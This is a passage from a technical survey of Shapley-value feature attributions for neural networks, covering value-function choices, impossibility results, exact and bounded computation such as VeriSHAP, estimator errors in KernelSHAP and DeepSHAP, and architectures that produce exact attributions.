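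Their next objection is about sparse data. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact values, then fixing any one feature narrows the data to this patient alone. The first feature fixed therefore gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model computes. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients must be.

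A further example also affects the marginal version. Let $x$ be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of $y$, and compare $\sqrt{x} + y$ with $x + y$ at $x = 2$. The slope in $x$ is larger in $x + y$ throughout the range from 1 to 3, yet the attribution of $x$ falls from about 0.032 to 0. This happens because the attribution averages over baselines on both sides of the input, and the gain relative to $x = 1$ and the loss relative to $x = 3$ cancel exactly for $x + y$ but not for $\sqrt{x} + y$. The consistency axiom does not apply here, because the marginal contribution of $x$ falls. Strengthening a feature's effect on the output can therefore shrink its attribution, even under a provably consistent rule.

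Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, and prove that the resulting Shapley value is the only method satisfying certain axioms about the model itself, not about the value function. The baseline can also reflect the purpose of the explanation. For example, a rejected loan applicant cannot change their age, so the baseline can use the applicant's own age, which then receives no credit. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and mixing it with the input can produce unrealistic cases, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels. Where no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many, which gives the marginal version.

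Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two versions depends on the application. They describe the marginal version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data, and report that the marginal version performs better in credit-risk modeling and the conditional version in biological discovery. Their distinction seems right to us, because a loan applicant needs to know which inputs the model uses, whereas a biologist may want two genes that always vary together to share the attribution.

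In practice, it is often hard to tell whether a method uses the conditional or the marginal version. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Lundberg and Lee defined their method with the conditional version but proposed an estimation procedure that computes the marginal one. The conditional version also requires an unknown distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard but notes that users must estimate the distribution for each coalition.

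Correlated features cause problems even after a value function is chosen. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the Lean software, that no ranking of such features can meet three demands at once: matching each model's attributions, staying the same across equally good models, and ordering every pair of features. For example, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ above are equally accurate, but the marginal version ranks $x_1$ first in one and $x_2$ first in the other, so no single ranking matches both. The paper's remedy is to average attributions over an ensemble of models and accept ties among correlated features.

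### Why attributions can fail to describe nearby behavior

People often use an attribution to predict how a small change in the input would affect the output, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many methods these predictions can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the marginal and single-baseline Shapley values satisfy both. Conditional Shapley values are not linear when features are correlated. In the example above,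 $x_1$ gets 1/2 in the two-feature model but would get 1 in a model with $x_1$ alone.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values outside a small neighborhood of the input, and the baseline distribution puts some weight there.
- The class of possible models includes every function that behaves in a chosen way inside the neighborhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Sufficiently large networks with rectified linear units meet this condition.

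A user sees the attribution and must decide between two local behaviors, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models with that behavior. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always giving the same answer gives 1 and 0. The theorem is that, for any way of turning attributions into decisions,

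$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which is what guessing achieves.

A one-feature example shows why a complete attribution need not reflect how a model behaves near the input. Let the input be 0 and the baseline 1. Within 0.1 of the input, one network computes $t$ and another computes $-t$. Beyond that, both run in a straight line to −1 at $t = 1$. Completeness forces the same attribution on both, $0 - (-1) = 1$, although raising the feature slightly raises one output and lowers the other. A third network that is flat near the input but has the same values at 0 and 1 also gets 1. Changing the output at the baseline can produce any other attribution without changing the behavior near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same attribution as in the one-feature model.

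Consistency does not prevent this, because the networks agree at the input and at the baseline. Their marginal contributions are therefore equal, and any consistent rule with a single baseline must give them the same attributions. This includes occlusion, which is not complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. The other is detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnosis should not depend on. The theorem covers only the worst case, so they also study averages. They consider simple models $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and show that with suitable baselines the attribution has the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of them.

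They then tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. To find the right answer, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The networks were small, so the results do not give error rates for large ones, but they show that ordinary training does not automatically avoid the theorem's bad cases.

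The theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey are therefore inaccurate when they summarize it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) helps explain why the tabular results were better. It proves that if a method is complete, linear and gives zero to features the model ignores, its attribution for a feature equals the slope times the feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature. When a network is nearly linear, these methods therefore nearly agree, and local questions are easy to answer. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness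 and the zero requirement too restrictive, and propose building attributions up from very simple functions, keeping only linearity from these axioms.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, one changes it at random many times and watches the output. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the feature, $n$ evaluations detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

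$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels and a 1% change in output, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a detection rate above 90%.

### Irrelevant features with larger scores than relevant ones

Another group of critics tests Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features that, held at their current values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. "Smallest" means that no feature can be dropped from the set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that an irrelevant feature also never belongs to a smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction.

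Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a two-feature example. With their free parameter set to 1/4, the model is:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $(1,1)$, holding $x_1$ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Let the value of a coalition be the average output over the absent features, with all four inputs equally likely. The empty coalition has value 3/4, {1} has 1, {2} has 5/4 and the full coalition has 1. The marginal contributions of $x_1$ are +1/4 and −1/4, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it is relevant. Those of $x_2$ are 1/2 and 0, so its Shapley value is 1/4 even though it is irrelevant.

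The marginal and conditional versions are equal here because the features are independent. Using the single baseline $(0,0)$ does not fix the problem either, since it gives the relevant feature 1/2 and the irrelevant one 1.

An obvious objection is that a four-row table is artificial. Létoffé and colleagues respond with a regression model that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast its output can change. For inputs between 0 and 2 and the same parameter, their model simplifies to

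$$\rho(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - 1), \qquad c = \begin{cases} 0 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1\\ 1 & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \le 1\\ 7(x_2-1) & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \ge 1\\ 2 - x_2 & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

When $x_1 = 1$, the output is exactly 1 for every $x_2$. The coalition values at $(1,1)$ are the same as in the table, so the scores are again 0 and 1/4. For regression, their definition of relevance counts two outputs as equal if they differ by less than a small threshold. They also sketch a construction for models with any number of derivatives, and prove that for any number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. These are existence proofs for independent, uniformly distributed features, and they do not establish how often trained networks behave this way.

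The critics' own papers state and answer most of the objections. One objection is that their notion of relevance is only one choice among several. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a feature irrelevant under their definition is also irrelevant if only the sets with the fewest features count as explanations. A more basic defense of Shapley values follows from Chen and colleagues' view that the right value function depends on the application. A Shapley value measures how the expected output changes as features become known, and in the example, learning $x_2 = 1$ raises the expectation from 3/4 to 5/4 when $x_1$ is unknown. On this view the score correctly measures that change, which is different from relevance as the critics define it. This defense is correct but limited, because users commonly take a score of zero to mean that a feature made no contribution, and the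 example shows that this is wrong.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to coalitions that should not count when explaining a prediction. Results for occlusion, which uses only the coalition of all other features, support this. In the example, occlusion gives −1/4 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. In any classifier, it gives an irrelevant feature zero, because changing that feature alone never changes the prediction. Since occlusion is consistent, the problem comes from the Shapley value's averaging, not from the consistency axiom. However, occlusion can also give zero to relevant features. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is 1, both are relevant at $(1,1)$, but removing one alone changes nothing.

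### One explanation for every masked input

A doctor might use an attribution to predict what a model would do without one of the features. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 of those units to three test results. Without the third result, the doctor would expect the model to recommend 2 units, but it might recommend 3 and attribute 1.5 to each of the remaining two results.

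Zhang and colleagues call an explanation method consistent if it produces the same explanatory function for every masked version of the input. This is unrelated to the consistency axiom, which compares two models on one input. They prove that no method can always be consistent in this sense, match the network's output on every masked input, and stay within a class of simple functions that does not contain the network. This is because a single function that matches the network everywhere is the network, which by assumption is not in the simple class.

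An additive explanation cannot match a model on every masked input if the features interact. Suppose $a_0 + a_1z_1 + a_2z_2$ explains $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline zero, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. Matching the three masked inputs with output 0 requires $a_0 = a_1 = a_2 = 0$, but then the explanation gives 0 for the full input, where the output is 1. The best fit under equal weights is the LIME fit from the previous section, which is wrong by exactly 1/4 on all four inputs.

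The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, so the useful part is the measurement of the trade-off. If a method uses several explanations for different groups of masked inputs, their total error plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of that average. Reducing the error therefore means letting the explanations differ or adding terms for pairs and triples of features. Zhang and colleagues used nine such explanations per image on ImageNet photographs divided into 16 regions. With at most one region masked, the explanations' error was 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients.

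A method can be consistent in one sense but not the other. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as inconsistent because it matches the network only on the original input and changes when features are removed. The equal-weight linear fit is consistent in both senses, but as a result it does not match the prediction it is supposed to explain.

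## Computing the consistent values exactly, within bounds or by sampling

The attributions reported for a neural network are usually estimates, which the consistency proofs do not cover. The estimation error can differ between two networks, so a feature's estimated attribution can fall when its exact Shapley value rises. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) calls this loss of the axioms under approximation the greatest unresolved issue in applications of the Shapley value, because the axioms are the justification given for most of those applications.

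People use estimates because exact values take a lot of computation. With $d$ features, the formula needs the model's output for $2^d$ coalitions. That is about a million for 20 features, a billion for 30 and 18 billion billion for 64. Averaging over 100 reference inputs multiplies the work by 100.

### How hard exact computation is

Some models, including linear ones, have shortcuts for computing Shapley values. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) investigates which other models have them. It proves that when the features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

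One direction follows from local accuracy. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. For the other direction, the Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size, so it is enough to know the sum $V_k$ of the coalition values for each size $k$. Let $\mathbb{E}_z[f]$ be the average output after raising each feature's probability of matching the input from $p$ to $(p+z)/(1+z)$. Then

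$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} z^k\, V_k = (1+z)^d\; \mathbb{E}_z[f].$$

Computing the average for $d+1$ values of $z$ gives $d+1$ linear equations, which determine all the sums.

Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, because the averages of these models are too. For logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing even the average output over uniformly random inputs is #P-hard. That is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. The result extends to sigmoid networks, since a single unit is one of them. It holds for both the marginal and the conditional value function, because the two agree when features are independent.

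Using a single baseline removes the average over data, but computing Shapley values remains hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a voting game, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if it reaches a quota. A sigmoid network can imitate the game, with features as players. A player's Shapley value in the network then shows whether that player's votes can ever change the result, which is hard to decide. Even deciding whether an attribution exceeds a tiny threshold is therefore hard in general. The paper proves a similar result for recurrent networks with rectified linear units.

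These are worst-case results, and some kinds of network are easier. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study models that can be written as tensor networks, which represent a huge table of outputs as small arrays multiplied together. If the arrays can be connected in any pattern, computing Shapley values is #P-hard. If the arrays form a chain with one array per feature, known as a tensor train, and the data distribution has the same form, computing the values takes polynomial time. The Shapley weights can also be written as a chain, so an algorithm can sum over all coalitions one feature at a time. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

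The same paper applies this to binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Each unit switches on when at least $R$ of its inputs match the signs of its weights. Converting such a network to a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$, where $W$ is the width (the number of units in a layer), times a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. For $R = 10$, $R^W$ is 1,000 at width 3 and 10 billion at width 10. Narrow binarized networks are therefore tractable even when deep, while wide ones are hard even with one hidden layer. With ordinary real-valued weights, even a single sigmoid unit is hard, so keeping the network narrow does not help.

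Some architectures, such as HarsanyiNet, compute exact Shapley values in one pass, and other networks learn to output estimates of them. For an ordinary trained network, the choice is between bounds and estimates.

### VeriSHAP: bounds that close in on the exact value

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, introduce VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. It uses tools from neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. For one feature $i$, it works as follows:

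1. Put all coalitions without feature $i$ into one group, or branch.
2. Give every other feature a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the switches take any value in between. Pass these ranges through the network layer by layer. The result is a lower and an upper limit on the marginal contribution of $i$ that hold for every coalition in the branch.
3. Multiply both limits by the branch's total Shapley weight. If the branch fixes $s$ features, $r$ of them as present, this weight is $1/\bigl[(s+1)\binom{s}{r}\bigr]$. Adding up the results for all branches gives bounds on the Shapley value.
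4. Take the branches that contribute most to the gap between the bounds and split each on one feature, into coalitions with it and coalitions without it. Repeat from step 2.

The process must end, because at worst every branch holds a single coalition, for which the bounds are exact. A user can stop earlier and still have valid bounds.

The network $p(x) = \max(0, x_1+x_2-3)$, used earlier to compare attribution methods, needs one split to give the exact Shapley value of $x_2$. At $(1,3)$ with baseline zero, the output is 0 when $x_2$ is absent and between 0 and 1 when it is present, depending on whether $x_1$ is also present. The Shapley value is therefore between 0 and 1. Splitting on $x_1$ gives two branches of weight 1/2. Adding $x_2$ changes the output by exactly 0 without $x_1$ and by exactly 1 with it, so both bounds become 1/2.

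Boetius and colleagues run a version that bounds the coalition values themselves, so the same branches serve every feature. A branch then needs no further splitting once the network's output is provably the same for all its coalitions. On an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 regions, this happened so often that VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds, despite the $2^{64}$ coalitions. The network was small and convolutional, and the baseline was zero.

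Boetius and colleagues also tested fully connected networks on tabular data, with 100 reference inputs and a limit of ten minutes on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. The table gives median run times over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means that half the width of each interval is at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
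| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | failed | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | failed | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | 32, 32 | failed | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | 8, 8 | failed | 37 s | 322 s | failed |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | failed | 49 s | 322 s | failed |
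| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | failed | 269 s | failed | failed |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | failed | 13 s | failed | failed |

Enumeration, which evaluates every coalition, is faster for up to 20 features but runs out of memory beyond that. In these tests, VeriSHAP computes exact values for up to 25 features and reaches the 1% level for up to 30.

Beyond that, the number of features is a poor guide to whether VeriSHAP will succeed. It could not compute tight bounds for three other networks, with 28, 56 and 58 features. The one with 56 features had only two layers of four units. The sonar network had more features and more units, but took 13 seconds to reach the 10% level. The shape of the function a network computes matters more than the network's size. In single-layer networks for the mushroom data, the run time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters as the number of hidden units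 increased from one to 32,768. But changing the activation function of the eight-unit network from rectified linear to tanh, which has no flat or straight pieces, raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds.

Users can often tell early whether VeriSHAP will succeed. Across the tabular networks, the width of the first bounds correlated strongly with the number of branches needed to reach the 10% level (0.956 on logarithmic scales). These networks are tiny by current standards, so for now VeriSHAP is mainly useful for checking estimates on small models.

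### How KernelSHAP introduces error

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, is LIME's linear fit with the weighting, mentioned earlier, that returns exact Shapley values. A coalition of size $s$ gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}.$$

Exact values generally require all $2^d$ coalitions of the $d$ features. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of coalitions, and the error depends on which ones it draws. It gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the fit always matches both. The estimates therefore add up to the right total even when the split between features is badly wrong, so checking the sum cannot detect this error.

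If features do not interact, the sample does not matter. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, notes that KernelSHAP is exact for an additive value function as soon as the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine the coefficients. Interactions cause the error. Compare two models at $(1,1,1)$ with baseline zero:

$$f = x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, \qquad f' = 1.5\,x_1x_2x_3.$$

In both models, the marginal contribution of $x_3$ is 0 unless both other features are present. When they are, it rises from 1 in the first model to 1.5 in the second, so the Shapley value of $x_3$ rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose the sample contains only the coalitions {1} and {2}. Both have value 0, so the fit gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ nothing and $x_3$ the whole output, which is 2 in the first model and 1.5 in the second. The estimate for $x_3$ falls although the sample is the same for both models.

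A simpler estimator draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's marginal contribution over them. If the two networks share the same orders and reference inputs, this estimator is consistent for any number of orders, by the same two-line proof as the Shapley value. If each network gets fresh orders, the weights differ and consistency is no longer guaranteed. Sharing orders adds no computation, but it does not make the estimates accurate. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model evaluations than this estimator for similar accuracy.

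### How DeepSHAP introduces error

DeepSHAP, introduced earlier as Deep SHAP, makes an error that more computation does not reduce. It divides each network component's Shapley value by the change in that component's input to get a slope-like multiplier. It then multiplies these along the paths from output to input, as the chain rule does for derivatives, and multiplies the result by each feature's difference from its average or baseline.

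In $p$, the multiplier is 1/4, so $x_2$ gets 3/4 instead of the exact 1/2. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes this as computing an exact value for the hidden unit and then passing it back linearly. The linear step does not account for the fact that neither feature can activate the unit alone.

Because of this error, a feature's DeepSHAP attribution can fall when its Shapley value rises. For example, if $p$ is replaced with $1.2\,q$, where $q(x) = \max(0, x_1 + \tfrac13 x_2 - 1)$, the contribution of $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.2 when $x_1$ is present and stays at 0 when $x_1$ is absent. The Shapley value of $x_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but its DeepSHAP attribution falls from 0.75 to 0.6.

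Dividing a unit's inputs into more groups than the one or two that DeepLIFT's rules use can reduce the error, but *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DASP, a method that passes uncertainty through the network, is less biased than DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds. The same is true of ShapNets, a special architecture whose hidden units each have only a few inputs.

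### When an error can hide or reverse a rise

Suppose that a feature's marginal contribution rises by at least $\delta$ in every coalition. The Shapley weights add up to 1, so the exact value also rises by at least $\delta$. If each estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value, the reported change satisfies

$$\hat\phi_i(f',x) - \hat\phi_i(f,x) \;\ge\; \delta - 2\varepsilon.$$

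If the exact attribution rises by $\delta = 0.02$ and each estimate can be off by up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the reported attribution can fall by as much as 0.08. For example, the exact value might go from 0.30 to 0.32 while the estimate goes from 0.35 to 0.27. The error bound rules out a reported fall only if $\delta \ge 2\varepsilon$, which here means a rise of at least 0.10.

For a sampling method, the error bound holds only with some probability. If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value with probability 99%, two estimates are both within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 98%. Comparing 20 features across two networks takes 40 estimates, and the guaranteed probability that all are within $\varepsilon$ drops to 60%. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) builds error tolerances and a failure probability into the axioms.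 One of its conditions requires that two features in the same model keep their order up to the tolerance.

Certified intervals, such as VeriSHAP's, work differently. Let the intervals for the feature be $[l,u]$ in $f$ and $[l',u']$ in $f'$.

- If $l' \ge u$, the exact value did not fall.
- If $u' < l$, it did fall. By the consistency theorem, the feature's marginal contribution must then have fallen in at least one coalition, so the axiom's condition does not hold.
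- If the intervals overlap, the order may be unknown, and the user can tighten the bounds.

If each interval has half-width $h$, its midpoint is within $h$ of the exact value, so a rise of at least $2h$ cannot appear as a fall in the midpoints. To guarantee that the intervals separate, the rise must be at least $4h$. At the 1% level with an output of 1, $h$ is at most 0.01, so a rise of 0.02 cannot appear as a fall, but proving that the value did not fall may require tighter bounds. For the automobile network, reaching this level took a median of 213 seconds per input, and a comparison requires one run for each model.

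### Measured errors on neural networks

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact values, so most tests use few features. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples per image to explain a digit classifier pixel by pixel, but with 784 pixels there are about $10^{236}$ coalitions, far too many to compute exact values for comparison. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) tests estimators on two larger networks by grouping their inputs, using 30 predictions from each network. The image classifier has 16 image regions as features and the sentiment classifier has 14 words or word pieces, which gives 65,536 and 16,384 coalitions respectively.

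Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's exact values to test estimators on the mushroom, credit default and automobile networks. They increased the number of samples until the GPU ran out of memory and repeated each estimate 100 times. They recorded the largest error for any feature because the condition above depends on it. Neither KernelSHAP nor the newer TreeMSR matched VeriSHAP's accuracy at any sample size that fitted in memory.

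At the largest sample sizes, 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three networks, compared with 25, 133 and 316 seconds for VeriSHAP's exact values. A single run takes a few seconds, but its error can't be judged from that run alone. Estimates are therefore more practical when rough values are enough, while VeriSHAP is better for small changes on networks it can handle.

In a separate comparison with a single baseline, LeverageSHAP, which chooses coalitions by their influence on the regression, had lower average errors than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

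Theory also favors LeverageSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many samples are enough for the leading term of the average squared error to dominate. This number grows as $d\log^2 d$ for LeverageSHAP and $d\log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP. The constants in these rates are unknown, so users cannot calculate from the rates how many samples a particular network needs.

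Most comparisons report the mean squared error over all features, which can hide a large error in one of them. With 25 features, a mean squared error of 0.0001 could mean that every feature is off by about 0.01, or that one is off by 0.05 and the rest are exact. A reported fall in one feature's attribution may therefore be an estimation error even when the average error is low.

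## Networks built to produce consistent attributions

A network avoids estimation error if it computes exact Shapley values as part of making its prediction. The consistency proof then applies to the attributions that users see. Several architectures do this by restricting how the network combines features, which reduces accuracy or requires more computation.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature a function of its own and adds up the results:

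$$f(x) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) made each of these functions a small neural network that takes only its own feature as input, and trained the networks together. When feature $i$ joins a coalition, only its own term changes, so its marginal contribution is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$ whichever other features are present. The Shapley value is an average of these identical contributions, so it equals the same difference. When two additive models with 64 features are compared, the axiom's $2^{63}$ inequalities per feature reduce to one.

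Agarwal and colleagues also shift each function so that its average over the training data is zero. The shifted values are exact Shapley values under the marginal value function, which fills in absent features from the same data. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that this holds however strongly the features are correlated. Under the conditional value function, the proof needs independent features. In the earlier example where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the model $f = x_1$ has built-in attributions of 1 and 0, while the conditional Shapley values are 1/2 each.

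For yes-or-no predictions, an additive network sums the features' contributions to the log-odds, and a logistic function turns the total into a probability. The network's attributions are Shapley values of the log-odds, which can move in the opposite direction from Shapley values of the probability. Suppose the first feature adds 2 to the log-odds and the second adds nothing, starting from a probability of 0.5. After retraining, the first adds 2.1 and the second adds 5. The first feature's built-in attribution rises from 2 to 2.1, but its Shapley value for the probability falls from 0.38 to 0.20, because in half of the orders in which the features can be added, the second has already pushed the probability close to 1.

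Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for additive models. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that computing them for the final class label is #P-complete, because the threshold that turns the score into a label makes the output non-additive. Computing them for the score itself is #P-complete if the components are neural networks and the average runs over a continuous range of inputs, but easy if each feature takes only a fixed set of values. Averaging over a single baseline or a finite dataset is also easy, since it needs only one evaluation per data point.

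*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) trains an additive model to give conditional Shapley values instead. It hides random sets of features during training, chosen with KernelSHAP's weights, and the model has to match the expected output given the visible features, using only those features' functions. When $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the best fit gives each feature half of the output, as conditional Shapley values require. In general, though, a feature's conditional Shapley value also depends on the other features' values, so a function of that feature alone can only approximate it.

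The loss in performance from additivity depends on the task. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) compares additive and unrestricted models on tabular data. Lower is better for the two errors in the table. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Housing prices (error) | Year (error) | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Income (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
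| Additive network | 0.572 | 85.25 | 0.834 | 0.910 |
| Additive network with pair terms | 0.492 | 79.80 | 0.843 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary network | 0.501 | 78.48 | 0.835 | 0.914 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.443 | 78.53 | 0.844 | 0.928 |

The purely additive network is about as good as the ordinary one on the two classification tasks, but its error is 14% higher on housing prices and 9% higher on the Year data. The gap is much larger on images. Enouen and Liu classified photographs of 200 bird species with 65.0% accuracy using ResNet-50, a standard image network. An additive version, which scores each image patch separately, reached 33.2%. Scoring blocks of 3 × 3 patches raised accuracy only to 46.8%.

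Adding terms for pairs of features closes most of the gap on tabular data, but the credit for each pair term must then be divided between its two features. Bordt and von Luxburg show that a Shapley value consists of the feature's own term, half of every pair term it belongs to, a third of every triple term, and so on. This is true only for one way of writing the model. With a single baseline, each term must be zero whenever any of its features is at its baseline value. For example, with baseline zero, the Shapley values of $x_1 + x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ are 1.5 and 0.5. If the whole expression were treated as a single pair term, an equal split would give each feature 1.

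### Shallow ShapNets

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) allows features to interact, but only in small groups. Each Shapley module, the building block of these networks, contains a neural network $g$ that takes two to four features as input. The module runs $g$ on every subset of those features, setting the others to their baseline values, and outputs the Shapley values instead of $g$'s own output.

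A Shallow ShapNet has one layer of such modules, whose groups may overlap. It sums each feature's values across the modules to get that feature's attribution, then sums the attributions to get the prediction.

For example, let one module contain $x_1 + x_1x_2$ and another $2x_2x_3$, with all three features equal to 1 and baseline zero. The first module outputs 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The second outputs 1 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Summing over the modules gives attributions of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which add up to the prediction of 4.

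Wang and colleagues prove that these attributions are the exact Shapley values of the network's prediction. The argument has three steps:

1. Each module computes the Shapley values of its own function $g_j$ by enumeration. A feature outside the group never changes $g_j$, so its Shapley value is zero. Including such features in the game does not affect the others, because a random order of all features also puts the group's members in random order.
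2. The marginal contributions of a sum of functions are the sums of their marginal contributions, so the same is true of Shapley values. Each feature's total across modules is therefore its Shapley value for $F = \sum_j g_j$.
3. By local accuracy, the totals add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, which is the prediction. It differs from $F$ only by a constant, so it has the same marginal contributions and the same Shapley values.

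The published proof leaves out the constant $F(b)$, but this does not affect the result. Consistency holds for any trained weights, as long as the two networks being compared use the same baseline.

A module with $k$ features runs its inner network $2^k$ times, so two features take 4 runs and four take 16. Wang and colleagues estimate that the whole network needs about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters. The number of modules can also grow quickly, since a 28 × 28 pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples. The network cannot represent an interaction among a group of features unless some module takes all of them as input, so no number of two-feature modules can compute $x_1x_2x_3$.

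This limit hardly shows on small datasets. Wang and colleagues' network classified proteins in the Yeast dataset, which has 8 features, with 57.7% accuracy, and an ordinary network that needed a similar amount of computation reached 57.6%. On a breast tumor dataset with 30 features, their network reached 95.8% and the ordinary one 96.6%. A purely additive model was more accurate than both networks on both datasets, with 59.7% on Yeast and 96.9% on the tumors, so the tasks did not need interactions between features.

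Their synthetic regression task does not need them either. Its target is the product of 16 features plus the sum of their squares, with added noise. Every feature lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product never exceeds 0.000016 and the target is effectively additive.

### HarsanyiNet

HarsanyiNet removes the limit on group size by making each unit represent one interaction, which is zero unless all its features are present. It works as follows:

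1. Each feature enters as its difference from the baseline, $x_i - b_i$, so an absent feature has the value 0.
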